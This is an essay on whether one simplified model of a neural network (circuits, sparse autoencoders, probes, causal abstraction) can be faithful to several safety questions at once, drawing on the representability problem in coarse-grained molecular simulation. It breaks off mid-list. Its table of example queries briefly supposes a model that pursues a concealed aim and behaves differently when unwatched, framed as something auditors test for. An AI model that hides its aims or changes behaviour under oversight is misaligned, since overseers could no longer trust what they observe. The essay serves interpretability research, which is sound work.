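# Why one simplified model of a neural network may not be faithful to every safety question

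## What a simplified model of a network is, and what it can be faithful to

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain why neural networks produce the outputs they do. Its mechanistic branch looks inside the network, at the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A large language model computes far too many of these for anyone to read, so researchers work with stand-ins such as a short list of components, a dictionary of concepts or a small algorithm. Call such a stand-in, together with the map that links its parts to the network's parts, a simplified model. (The literature also uses "abstraction".)

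Safety researchers may want to know whether a network refuses harmful requests, whether it holds hazardous knowledge, and whether it pursues an aim that it conceals. Molecular simulation gives some reason to doubt that one simplified model can answer all of these questions. Chemists simplify their simulations by replacing many atoms with fewer particles, a step known as coarse-graining, and they often find that a model fitted to one property of a liquid gets another property wrong. To ask whether networks pose the same problem, we first need to define the simplified models and what it means for one of them to be right.

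### What a network computes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by stored weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The list at each layer is the network's activation there. Developers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose the weights themselves, and they usually do not know what steps the finished network carries out.

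Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the running vector and h′ is the same vector after attention has added to it. Attention consists of several "heads" that run in parallel and move information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Because every part adds to the same running vector, a researcher can ask what each one contributed.

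A researcher can also stop the computation midway, overwrite some activations and let it run on. That is an intervention. In the common form called activation patching, one picks a set of components S, replaces their activations with reference values, and records how far some score M moves:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

M might be the difference between the network's scores for a right and a wrong answer. The reference values may come from a run on a different input, or they may be zeros or averages. Using zeros or averages is called ablation, and it removes what S contributed.

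### The main kinds of simplified model

Trying to simplify a network by describing its neurons one by one mostly fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Researchers have therefore looked for other units. Whichever units they use, a full explanation has two parts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "what" (an algorithm) and the "where" (its location in the network). Without the location, researchers can't tell which activations to change when testing the algorithm.

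**Low-dimensional projections** are the oldest kind of simplified model. Principal component analysis produces one by keeping the few directions along which activations vary most and dropping the rest. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. The directions the method keeps may not be the ones that matter for a given question.

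**Circuits** keep some of the network's own components and connections and discard the others. A well-known example continues repeated text, so that after "A B C A B" the network predicts "C". An early attention head writes information about the previous token into each position. At the second B, a later head attends to the position whose previous token was B, which holds C, and raises the score of C as the next token. Few circuits are this simple. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

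**Feature dictionaries** describe activations instead of components. A feature is a property that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary D of such directions and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

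‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. No safety question appears anywhere in this objective. If the dictionary turns out to serve one, that is a welcome side effect.

**Replacement models** run in the network's place. One recent method replaces a language model's MLPs with sparse substitutes called cross-layer transcoders, keeps the original attention, and traces which features influence which others on a given prompt. A common check on such substitutes is the fraction of the network's predictive performance that remains after the swap. This fraction is an average over ordinary text, so a substitute could score close to 1 and still go wrong on some rare kind of input.

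**High-level algorithms** are procedures that a person can follow, which the researcher writes down first and then looks for in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and then compares them. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on a base input, such as a triangle and a triangle followed by a triangle and a square, where the answer is False. They then take the neurons that supposedly store "first pair equal" and give them the values they have on another input, whose first pair is a square and a triangle. Now neither pair should count as equal, so the output should change to True. This swap is called an interchange intervention,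 and the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and verified that the two agreed on every permitted swap, including more than half a million that set both variables at once.

The most extreme simplification is a **probe**, a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A probe has no internal steps to compare with the network's, and it can answer only one question. It may not answer even that question well, because a property can be readable from the activations even if the network never uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language network that had entirely random weights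 and so had learned nothing.

### Faithful to what?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that look better and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

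Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and anyone who looks for inputs where it differs from the model will find some. They conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" or "not faithful" is of little use, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space.

Once faithfulness comes in degrees, somebody has to choose the scale. Geiger and colleagues list the choices that any such measure contains:

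- a way to score how similar two states are
- a probability distribution over the interventions to try
- a statistic that boils the scores down to one number
- a cutoff, for anyone who wants a yes or no

One of their toy examples shows that a simplified model's faithfulness depends on the inputs, the error statistic and the question. Suppose the "network" adds whole numbers, and the simplified model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 12 + 25, the simplified model gives 10 + 20 = 30, which matches the true sum, 37, rounded down. For 17 + 25 it gives 30 again, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The average error is 4.5, the worst error is 10, and the model is exactly right 55% of the time. It is always right when every input ends in zero, but it is useless for determining whether the true sum is odd.

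Faithfulness is a relation between a simplified model, a network and a query. A query is a safety question made precise enough to test by specifying the inputs, the allowed interventions, the output measured and the error tolerated. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a surrogate for a chosen distribution of queries, and also takes into account the class of explanations one is willing to accept.

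*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they go through the same steps. A query that allows no interventions can test only behavioural faithfulness.

Here are the three safety questions from above in this form. The numbers are invented, and another evaluator could reasonably fill in every cell differently.

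| Question | Inputs | Interventions | Output measured | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse harmful requests? | Harmful requests, plus harmless ones in similar wording | None | Whether the reply is a refusal | Simplified model and network agree on 99% of requests |
| Does it hold hazardous knowledge? | Technical questions on a dangerous subject, each in several phrasings | Ablation of whatever produces refusals | Share of correct answers | Within 2 percentage points of the network's share |
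| Does it pursue a concealed aim? | Tasks where the suspected aim and the assigned task call for different actions, with and without signs of oversight | Swaps of activations between watched and unwatched runs | The action taken over the whole task | At most 1 missed case in 1,000; false alarms matter less |

The rows require different things of a simplified model. One that contained only the refusal mechanism might do very well on the first row but be no help with the second, where that mechanism is the first part to stop working. An average is almost no use for the third row, because the cases that matter may be rare.

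*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines explanations that mark the important parts of an input, and shows that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a film review might contain two glowing words, either of which is enough for a classifier to call the review positive. An explanation that marks only one of them passes a test of sufficiency, because the classifier still calls the review positive when that word is all that's left. The same explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the verdict also stays the same when that word is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine what it claims, and that people's use of the explanation has to settle that. Once it is settled, the score is a fact about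 the model, so faithfulness is not a matter of taste.

A network may run one particular algorithm, and a faithful explanation may simply be one that describes it, as a realist would argue. Even then, we need tests to distinguish that algorithm from others, and those tests are queries.

### Three ways to fail

A simplified model can let its user down in three ways that people often confuse.

The first is a representability problem, which a metro map illustrates. The map is excellent for planning a change of trains but poor for judging how far apart two stations are. Redrawing it to scale on the same sheet of paper would fix the distances, but the central stations would be too crowded to read. No single sheet of that size works well for both questions, even though both are about the same city.

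Transferability is about a change of conditions when the question stays the same. For example, a cook who has learned at the coast how long to boil an egg will undercook it in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature.

An explanation is non-identifiable when the test for it is too weak to rule out the alternatives. A restaurant bill of £40 fits many different orders, so the total alone isn't enough to work out which one the table had. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of a network as incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify in the same way, but posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

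Given a fixed class of acceptable simplified models, such as all circuits below a certain size, let E(q) be the set of models in that class that meet the tolerance on query q.

- Representability problem: for two queries on the same inputs, E(q₁) and E(q₂) each have members, but they have none in common.
- Transferability problem: a model belongs to E(q) but drops out when q changes only in its inputs.
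- Non-identifiability: E(q) contains several incompatible models.

Only the representability problem directly shows that a model faithful to one safety question must sacrifice some faithfulness to another. A transfer failure may only mean that nobody fitted the model on the new inputs, and fitting it on both sets might fix the problem. Non-identifiability, if anything, weakens the case for a trade-off, because when many models pass the first test, one of them may also pass the second. In practice, though, a researcher who picks one without checking the second test may pick one that fails it.

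The definition also requires strong evidence. If a dictionary does well on one task and badly on another, this shows only that this dictionary is in E(q₁) and outside E(q₂). A better one of the same size might be in both. The evidence required also depends on the class of models allowed, because the network itself, counted as its own model, is perfectly faithful to every query. If there is a trade-off, it comes from requiring the model to be small or readable, so anyone claiming that no single model is enough has to specify how small and how readable.

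## Evidence from molecular simulation

Chemists who simulate liquids can specify exactly which simplified models they allow. For one class of models, they can also prove that at most one member gets the liquid's structure right. They therefore need to check only that model to learn whether any member of the class gets both the structure and another property, such as energy, right. Interpretability researchers have no comparable way to check this, so this section examines the liquid case in detail.

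### From water molecules to round particles

A molecular dynamics simulation calculates the forces on every molecule, moves each one a tiny step and repeats. In the TIP4P-Ew model of water, each molecule has three electric charges, one on each hydrogen and one at an extra point on the line that bisects the angle between the two oxygen-hydrogen bonds. The oxygens also repel each other at close range and attract a little further out. For each pair of molecules, the computer calculates nine forces between charges and one between oxygens, and the result depends on which way both molecules are facing.

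Coarse-graining replaces each molecule with one round particle. The map places this particle at the position of the molecule's oxygen atom. The particles interact only through a pair potential v(r), a curve that gives the energy of two particles at distance r. The slope of the curve gives the force between them. The class of allowed models is the set of all such curves.

Four properties of the liquid matter in what follows, all of them at a fixed temperature and density (a "state point"):

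- Pair structure, g(r), is the number of particles at distance r from a given particle, relative to the number that would be there if the particles ignored each other.
- Internal energy, U, is the average energy of the interactions.
- Virial pressure, P, is the pressure that follows from the forces between the particles.
- Compressibility, χ, is how readily the liquid shrinks under pressure at constant temperature.

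For N particles that interact only in pairs, at density ρ and temperature T (with k for Boltzmann's constant), the formulas are:

U = 2πNρ ∫ v(r) g(r) r² dr

P = ρkT − (2πρ²/3) ∫ v′(r) g(r) r³ dr

ρkTχ = 1 + 4πρ ∫ [g(r) − 1] r² dr

The formula for compressibility doesn't contain the potential v(r) and holds for any kind of interaction, so a model with the right pair structure has the right compressibility. Energy and pressure depend on both the pair structure and the potential.

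### Fitting the energy and fitting the structure

*Representability problems for coarse-grained water potentials* (Johnson, Head-Gordon and Louis, 2007) begins with a fluid simpler than water. Its particles are already round, but they interact in threes as well as in pairs. Two particles have a pair energy w₂, and a third particle nearby adds an energy w₃ that depends on the positions of all three. Three-body forces take a lot of computation to simulate, so a chemist might want to drop w₃ and adjust the pair potential to make up for it. The chemist would then have to decide how large the adjustment should be.

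Suppose the chemist wants the right internal energy. A group of three particles contains three pairs, so each pair has to carry a third of the group's extra energy, averaged over the possible positions of the third particle:

δv_U(r) = ⅓ ρ ∫ w₃ [g₃ / g(r)] d³r₃

Here g₃ is the three-particle counterpart of g(r). A chemist who wants the right pair structure gets a different adjustment. At low density it is:

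δv_g(r) = kTρ ∫ [1 − exp(−w₃/kT)] g(r₂₃) g(r₃₁) d³r₃

If w₃ is small compared with kT, the square bracket is roughly w₃/kT. At low density g₃/g(r) is also roughly g(r₂₃) g(r₃₁). The two integrals are then the same, and all that distinguishes the adjustments is the factor in front:

δv_U / δv_g ≈ 1/3

The structure needs the larger adjustment because the chance of finding two particles at a given distance depends on all the energy that the third particle adds, not just one-third of it. Louis (2010) points out in *No free lunch for effective potentials* that physicists had known about this factor of three for almost forty years. Fitting the pressure requires an adjustment different from both of these, as van der Hoef and Madden found in a study of liquid argon cited by Johnson and colleagues.

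Both adjustments also contain g(r), which changes with temperature and density, so a potential fitted at one state point will be somewhat wrong at another. This is called the transferability problem. The factor of three is separate from this problem because it appears even when the conditions stay the same.

### Why a cleverer pair potential does not help

So far this shows only that two recipes disagree. Many potentials reproduce the internal energy U, because it is a single number and adding to v(r) any function whose integral against g(r) is zero leaves it unchanged. One of these potentials may also give the right structure but not have been found yet.

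A theorem that Henderson published in 1974 rules this out in most cases. It says that two pair potentials that produce the same g(r) at the same state point can differ only by a constant. The proof is short. Take two potentials v₀ and v₁, with structures g₀ and g₁, and let V₀ and V₁ be the total energies they assign to an arrangement of the particles. Now turn one liquid gradually into the other by using the blend V₀ + λ(V₁ − V₀) and raising λ from 0 to 1. Along the way, the average of V₁ − V₀ changes at a rate of minus its variance divided by kT. A variance is never negative, so the average can only fall, and it stays level only if V₁ − V₀ is the same for every arrangement. Because each total energy is a sum over pairs, the averages depend on the arrangement only through g(r), and the result becomes:

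∫ [v₁(r) − v₀(r)] [g₁(r) − g₀(r)] r² dr ≤ 0

The two sides are equal only if the potentials differ by a constant. If g₁ and g₀ are the same, the left side is zero, so the potentials differ by at most a constant. The convention that particles far apart do not interact then fixes the constant.

A chemist can therefore find the one pair potential that gives the right structure and calculate its energy. If the energy is wrong, no pair potential gives both the right structure and the right energy. If E(q) is the set of models that meet the tolerance on query q, then E(structure) has one member, and this calculation shows whether it is also in E(energy).

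Some of the theorem's limits matter for the comparison with networks. It doesn't guarantee that a suitable potential exists. *Uncertainty-Aware Liquid State Modeling from Experimental Scattering Measurements* (2024) adds that nobody knows g(r) exactly for a real liquid, because researchers have to infer it from scattering data. For one glassy material, separate runs of a standard inference method gave structures that differed by about 16%. Henderson's original proof also has a gap where it passes from a finite sample to an infinite liquid. Frommer, Hanke and Jansen (2019), in *A note on the uniqueness result for the inverse Henderson problem*, prove a version for infinite liquids, but it takes the full pair correlation function as given, and they leave open whether g(r) alone is enough.

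Uniqueness also holds only among pair potentials. According to *A variational framework for the inverse Henderson problem of statistical mechanics* (2022), infinitely many probability distributions over arrangements share the same pair structure at low density, but only one of them comes from a pair potential. So a liquid's pair structure determines a single explanation only if we restrict the kind of explanation allowed.

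Finally, the theorem applies only to exact agreement. If some error is allowed, E(structure) has many members, and one of them may also have the right pressure. Chemists fit models to several properties at once, which makes the fit to each property somewhat less accurate.

### The test on water

How much any of this matters in practice is a question for simulation. Johnson and colleagues simulated 1,728 TIP4P-Ew molecules in a box about 40 ångströms wide, at densities from 0.88 to 1.30 grams per cubic centimetre and temperatures from 235 to 310 kelvin. At each state point they fitted a separate pair potential to the structure of the oxygens, starting from an approximate solution and then correcting it repeatedly:

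v_new(r) = v_old(r) + kT ln[g_old(r) / g_target(r)]

If the round particles have too many neighbours at some distance, the logarithm is positive, so the potential rises there and pushes those neighbours away. The correction is zero when the two structures match. Johnson and colleagues then compared other properties of the round particles with those of the original molecules.

| Property | Round particles compared with TIP4P-Ew |
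|---|---|
| Pair structure | Matches, by construction |
| Compressibility | Matches, because it follows from the pair structure |
| Virial pressure | Wrong, and in some regions it falls when the density rises |
| Internal energy | Wrong |
| Angles between neighbours | A peak at the tetrahedral angle, as in water, but too many close-packed triangles at 60° |
| Speed of diffusion | About ten times too fast |

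Louis reports that at some state points the simplified model's pressure, in dimensionless form, was almost a hundred times that of the original model. *Adaptive resolution molecular dynamics simulation through coupling to an internal particle reservoir* (2011) reports that another one-particle water model, which also matched the structure, had a pressure of about 6,200 bar when it should have been 1 bar. Its compressibility was right, but correcting the pressure of such a model changes the compressibility by a factor of five.

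Dunn, Foley and Noid (2016), in *van der Waals perspective on coarse-graining*, explain why the pressure is so sensitive. The function g(r) mostly reflects the short-range repulsion that keeps particles apart. The attraction that holds a liquid together varies little from one arrangement to the next, so it barely affects g(r). A model fitted to g(r) therefore misses this attraction, and without it the pressure rises sharply.

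The results on diffusion are more encouraging. Squeezing most liquids slows their molecules down, but over a range of densities, squeezing cold water speeds its molecules up. The round particles did the same, and their diffusion reached its maxima and minima at nearly the right densities, even though the model was not fitted to any data on motion. Johnson and colleagues call this a remarkable success. However, the reduced model did not reproduce water's best-known oddity, a temperature at which its density peaks.

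Even the success with diffusion depended on fitting a new potential at every density. When Johnson and colleagues used any one of the potentials at all densities, the anomaly disappeared. A family of models reproduced the trend, but fitting each one required a full simulation of water at that state point, which limits the family's use for prediction.

Johnson and colleagues chose water because it is close to a worst case. Much of its behaviour depends on how its molecules are oriented relative to their neighbours, and a round particle has no orientation. The errors in energy and pressure were much smaller in an earlier study of polymers that Louis worked on.

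### The reply from polymers

Louis nevertheless believes that representability problems are widespread in soft matter, the class of materials that includes polymers. He argues that a simple potential is a compromise, and that fitting one quantity too closely can make others worse.

Polymer researchers have disputed this. McCarty, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analytical coarse-graining method which preserves the free energy*, replace each long chain in molten polyethylene with a single soft sphere or a string of several. They derive the potential from equations that relate a liquid's structure to the forces in it, whereas most methods adjust the potential until a simulation gives the right results. They set the theory's one free parameter so that the predicted pressure matches detailed simulations. The reduced model then matches the detailed one in structure, compressibility, pressure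 and free energy, whether each chain is one sphere or several. Some of this agreement is weaker evidence because the pressure was used in the fit, but fitting a single number could not have produced all the rest.

McCarty and colleagues attribute the failures of other methods to the far end of the potential, where a long, weak repulsion gives way to a shallow attraction. Numerical methods tend to neglect this tail. The formula for pressure multiplies the force by r³, so weak forces between distant particles can contribute substantially to the pressure while barely affecting g(r). Guenza's (2015) review of this work, *Thermodynamically Consistent Coarse-Graining of Polymers*, adds that the potential reaches further as each sphere represents more of the chain. Cutting off the tail therefore causes larger errors in more simplified models.

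These results are consistent with Henderson's theorem, under which at most one pair potential reproduces the right structure. The theorem doesn't establish whether that potential also reproduces the right pressure, and it does so for these polymers but not for water. The polymer model has an advantage because each sphere covers a long stretch of chain, at least 30 units of polyethylene, and stretches of that length bend independently of one another, whereas a water molecule is not independent of its neighbours in this way.

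Guenza acknowledges that the polymer model's internal energy, entropy and heat capacity all change with the number of spheres per chain, because a sphere has no internal motions in which to store energy. Diffusion can also be too fast by orders of magnitude. Guenza concedes a good deal to Louis by advising researchers to work out which properties a model should conserve and how the others will change.

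Dunn and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that the choice between structure and thermodynamics may be a "false dichotomy". They fitted a three-particle model of heptane to the forces in a detailed simulation. The model described the structure well, but when they let its volume adjust to the pressure, it expanded by more than 10%. They then added an energy term that depends only on the total volume of the liquid. This term adds no forces between particles, so at a given volume it changes the pressure without changing the structure. With it, the model matched the density, pressure and compressibility of the detailed simulation almost exactly. The approach also worked on mixtures of heptane and toluene, including two that were not used in the fit.

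This solves part of the problem by changing the class of models. A potential plus a volume term is no longer just a pair potential, so Henderson's theorem no longer applies. Adding a single term to a class of models can remove a trade-off that was unavoidable within the original class, provided somebody knows which term to add.

### Reading the wrong quantity off the right model

For water, Johnson and colleagues got the wrong pressure from the virial formula but the right pressure by integrating the compressibility over density, even though the particles were the same in both calculations. This raises the question of whether the error was in the model or in using the virial formula to calculate its pressure.

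In *The Sensitivity and Representability of Coarse-Grained Models*, a dissertation that reprints a 2016 paper with Dama, Durumeric and Voth, Wagner (2017) argues that when a simplified model gives the wrong pressure, the formula used to calculate it is often to blame. Chemists tend to apply the formulas for atoms to the model's reduced particles, which leaves out the pressure contributed by the parts they removed. If simulation software reports a pressure of 1 atmosphere for such a model, the real system it represents could be at 1,000 atmospheres.

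Wagner's remedy is to redefine the quantity. For each arrangement R of the reduced particles, take all the detailed arrangements that the map sends to R, and average the detailed quantity over them:

A_reduced(R) = average of A_detailed over all detailed arrangements that map to R

A chain of rigid links with freely swivelling joints shows the difference. Its internal energy is zero in every arrangement. A simplified model keeps only the distance R between the chain's ends. The chain can be crumpled in many more ways than it can be stretched out, so the ends behave as if a spring pulled them together, with a potential of 3kTR²/(2Nb²) for N links of length b, up to a constant. Reading this potential as energy would wrongly imply that the chain stores energy when it stretches. Its energy is still zero, as the averaged definition correctly gives, and the pull comes entirely from entropy.

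The formula for atoms gets the size of the chain wrong in a similar way. For a chain of two links, each of length b, with its ends a distance R apart, the formula gives a squared radius of R²/4, but the correct average is (2b² + R²)/9. When the two ends touch, the formula gives a size of zero, even though the middle joint still sticks out.

This is also relevant to the losses Guenza lists. An effective potential is a free energy, so it combines energy and entropy. Separating the two requires knowing how the potential changes with temperature, which a fit at a single temperature can't show. Some representability problems are therefore transferability problems in another form. Dunn and colleagues likewise trace both kinds of problem to the information that coarse-graining moves from the particles into the potential.

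The problem persists even though machine-learned potentials, which can describe interactions among many particles at once, have made reduced models much more accurate. Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff (2026), in *Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching*, report better accuracy on proteins that were not in the training data, using a fiftieth of the training samples that common methods need. But *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins* (2026) notes that such models usually combine energy and entropy in one potential, which ties them to a single temperature. Fitting forces and energies together widened the temperature range.

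Louis had earlier tried a similar-looking correction, adding the extra term that appears in the textbook derivation of the pressure when a potential changes with density. For water, this made the agreement far worse. The result is compatible with Wagner's because the two corrections were applied to different potentials. Wagner's is exact for the true effective potential, which depends on the positions of all the particles at once. Louis applied the extra term to a fitted pair potential, which need not change with density as the true potential does. Louis repeats an old warning that density-dependent pair potentials are "mathematical constructs to be used in specified equations rather than physical quantities".

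Wagner's remedy can in principle remove much of the representability problem for the quantities one is prepared to redefine, but in practice the correct average is hard to work out for anything more complicated than a toy chain. Dannenhoffer-Lafage, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Compatible observable decompositions for coarse-grained representations of real molecular systems*, propose ways to fit it numerically. The remedy also makes the results depend less on the reduced model and more on the procedure for calculating quantities from it. In an extreme case Wagner mentions, one assigns the detailed model's average value to every arrangement of the reduced particles, which always gives the right average but uses nothing from the reduced model.

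### What carries over to neural networks

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder makes much the same choices as a chemist who fits a pair potential. The researcher picks a restricted family (dictionaries of a certain size and sparsity), a fitting target (low reconstruction error with few active features) and a range of conditions (the text that supplies the activations). Safety questions play no part in the fit, so the autoencoder may be unfaithful to them, just as a pair potential fitted to other properties of water can get its pressure wrong.

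Khot, Shiring and Savoie (2019), in *Evidence of information limitations in coarse-grained models*, separate errors caused by a model's restricted form from errors caused by the limited data used to fit it. The same distinction matters for a dictionary that misses hazardous knowledge. Adding chemistry text might solve the problem if the training text contained little of it, but more text won't help if no dictionary of that size can represent the knowledge along with everything else.

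If the analogy holds, the trade-off should be much more severe for some networks and questions than for others. Round particles are a poor model of water, where orientation matters, but a much better one of long polymers, where the discarded detail mostly averages out. Similarly, a circuit might work well for several questions if the discarded components contribute little to any of them, but fail if one question depends heavily on those components.

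Wagner's point about reading also applies to dictionaries. If researchers have labelled a dictionary feature "refusal", treating its activation as the network's whole tendency to refuse is like applying the formula for atoms to reduced particles, because the reconstruction error may contain some of that tendency too. Improving the rule for reading the dictionary might therefore help more than improving the dictionary itself.

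One of the chemists' solutions, using a larger and more complicated class of models, is less attractive for interpretability. Chemists simplify mainly to save computing time, so they can replace a pair potential with a machine-learned potential that nobody can read, as long as it runs fast. Interpretability researchers need a model that people can read, and a more complicated class sacrifices some of that readability.

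Henderson's theorem does not apply to neural networks. Its proof assumes that the reduced model's energy is a sum over pairs, and it uses the fact that a liquid in equilibrium visits each arrangement with a probability that depends only on the arrangement's energy and the temperature. A network has no such equilibrium, and circuits and feature dictionaries have no comparable uniqueness theorem. Uniqueness means that if a pair potential matches a liquid's pair structure but gets another property wrong, no other pair potential can match both. Without it, one failed dictionary doesn't rule out the others, so researchers would have to search through many models or find a different kind of proof.

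At equilibrium, chemists can also calculate some properties from others, such as compressibility from g(r). No known equation gives a dictionary's accuracy on refusals from its reconstruction error, so researchers have to measure both. Chemists can also have trouble predicting one property from another. Louis asks whether anyone could have predicted that a potential with such a good g(r) would do so badly on pressure, and leaves the question open.

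Networks are easier to study than liquids in one respect, though. Wagner shows that only the averaged definition gives correct averages under any extra forces a researcher applies to the reduced particles. Interchange interventions test a network in a similar way. A chemist usually needs a long simulation to get a reliable average under each new force, but a network can return an answer after a single run, so Geiger and colleagues could check every permitted swap on their small example.

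## What theorems say about serving several questions

### One number, two questions

Suppose a network's hidden state has only two parts, a and b. Part a is +10 or −10, part b is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. One safety question depends on the sign of a, and another on the sign of b. A simplified model may keep only one number computed from a and b, and a reader answers each question by comparing that number with a threshold.

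| Number kept | Possible values | Right about a | Right about b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10, −10 | 100% | 50% |
| b | 1, −1 | 50% | 100% |
| a/10 + b | 2, 0, −2 | 75% | 75% |
| a + b, one threshold per question | 11, 9, −9, −11 | 100% | 75% |
| a + b, three thresholds for b | 11, 9, −9, −11 | 100% | 100% |

The variance of a is 100 and that of b is 1, so keeping a preserves 99% of the total variance. Principal component analysis would therefore keep a, and the reader would have to guess the sign of b. The compromise a/10 + b gives both parts equal weight, but it is zero whenever the signs differ. That happens half the time, and the reader then has to guess on both questions.

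The sum a + b works better. A threshold at 0 always gives the sign of a. A threshold at 10 gives the correct sign of b in three cases out of four, and fails at −9, where b is positive but the sum is below 10. With thresholds at −10, 0 and 10, the reader can tell all four values apart, so it always gets both signs right.

With one threshold per question, no weighted sum αa + βb gets both signs right every time. Finding the sign of a requires a to move the sum more than b does, so 10|α| > |β|, and finding the sign of b requires the opposite. For this class of models and readers, that is a representability problem in the strict sense, because each question has a perfect model but no model is perfect for both. Two extra thresholds remove the problem, even though the model is still a single number. But if the model could keep only one bit of information, no reader could recover both signs, because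 a bit that gives the sign of a carries no information about b.

Anyone who claims a trade-off therefore has to specify what the reader may do as well as what the model may keep. Both need limits so that a person can understand them. A person can follow a reader with three thresholds, but one with thousands would itself need explaining.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of interventions

The example involved only reading a state, but many safety questions are about what happens when somebody changes one. Causal abstraction is the usual formal tool for those questions.

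It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from the others. An intervention i sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the remaining equations alone. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates the interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed i,

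τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Whether a simplified model is faithful depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, make the allowed interventions part of the model, and describe them as those "that we care about for some reason or other". In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The simplified model divides the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and records only each group's total and which side won. If the advertisements are all that anyone can change,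 the simplified model matches the detailed one exactly. But if someone can change the vote of voter 3, that change has no clear counterpart in the simplified model, because one vote doesn't determine the group's total. A campaign manager could therefore use the simplified model to choose advertisements, but it wouldn't help an investigator find out whether somebody bribed voter 3.

Each allowed intervention adds a condition, so allowing more of them can only reduce the number of algorithms that qualify. When no interventions are allowed, several counterintuitive maps pass the test, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out. Beckers and Halpern call it strong abstraction when every possible intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network. This test is demanding because, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes, access to every such intervention on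 a causal model is enough to identify the whole model.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains that restricting the set of interventions leaves only those "that can actually be abstracted". This makes sense mathematically, but it is a little worrying for safety, since an auditor may need the interventions that the restriction removes. The definitions also don't guarantee that the simplified model is right about the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a model makes valid claims about interventions but one of its abstractions does not.

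Geiger and colleagues show that researchers can build any grouping of a network's variables into an algorithm's variables from three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. They illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂

output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

To simplify it, they drop y₃, merge y₁ with y₂, and reduce the merged pair to one bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting algorithm outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0, which is correct for every pair of inputs.

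On inputs 5 and 3, y₁ is 2 and the network outputs 5. If we replace y₁ with 8, its value on inputs 9 and 1, the network outputs ½(8 + 0 + 8) = 8. The algorithm still outputs 5, because the first number is larger in both cases and so the bit stays the same. The algorithm is faithful to the network's behaviour but not to this swap, because the swap's effect depends on the size of the difference, which the last merge discarded.

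### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers change coordinates before they intervene. They use an invertible alignment map φ to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, and they assign some of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To intervene on one variable, they apply φ, overwrite that variable's coordinates, and convert back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

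Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is empty. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is a map under which the two agree on every interchange intervention, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
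- at every layer, each possible output follows from some setting of the activations
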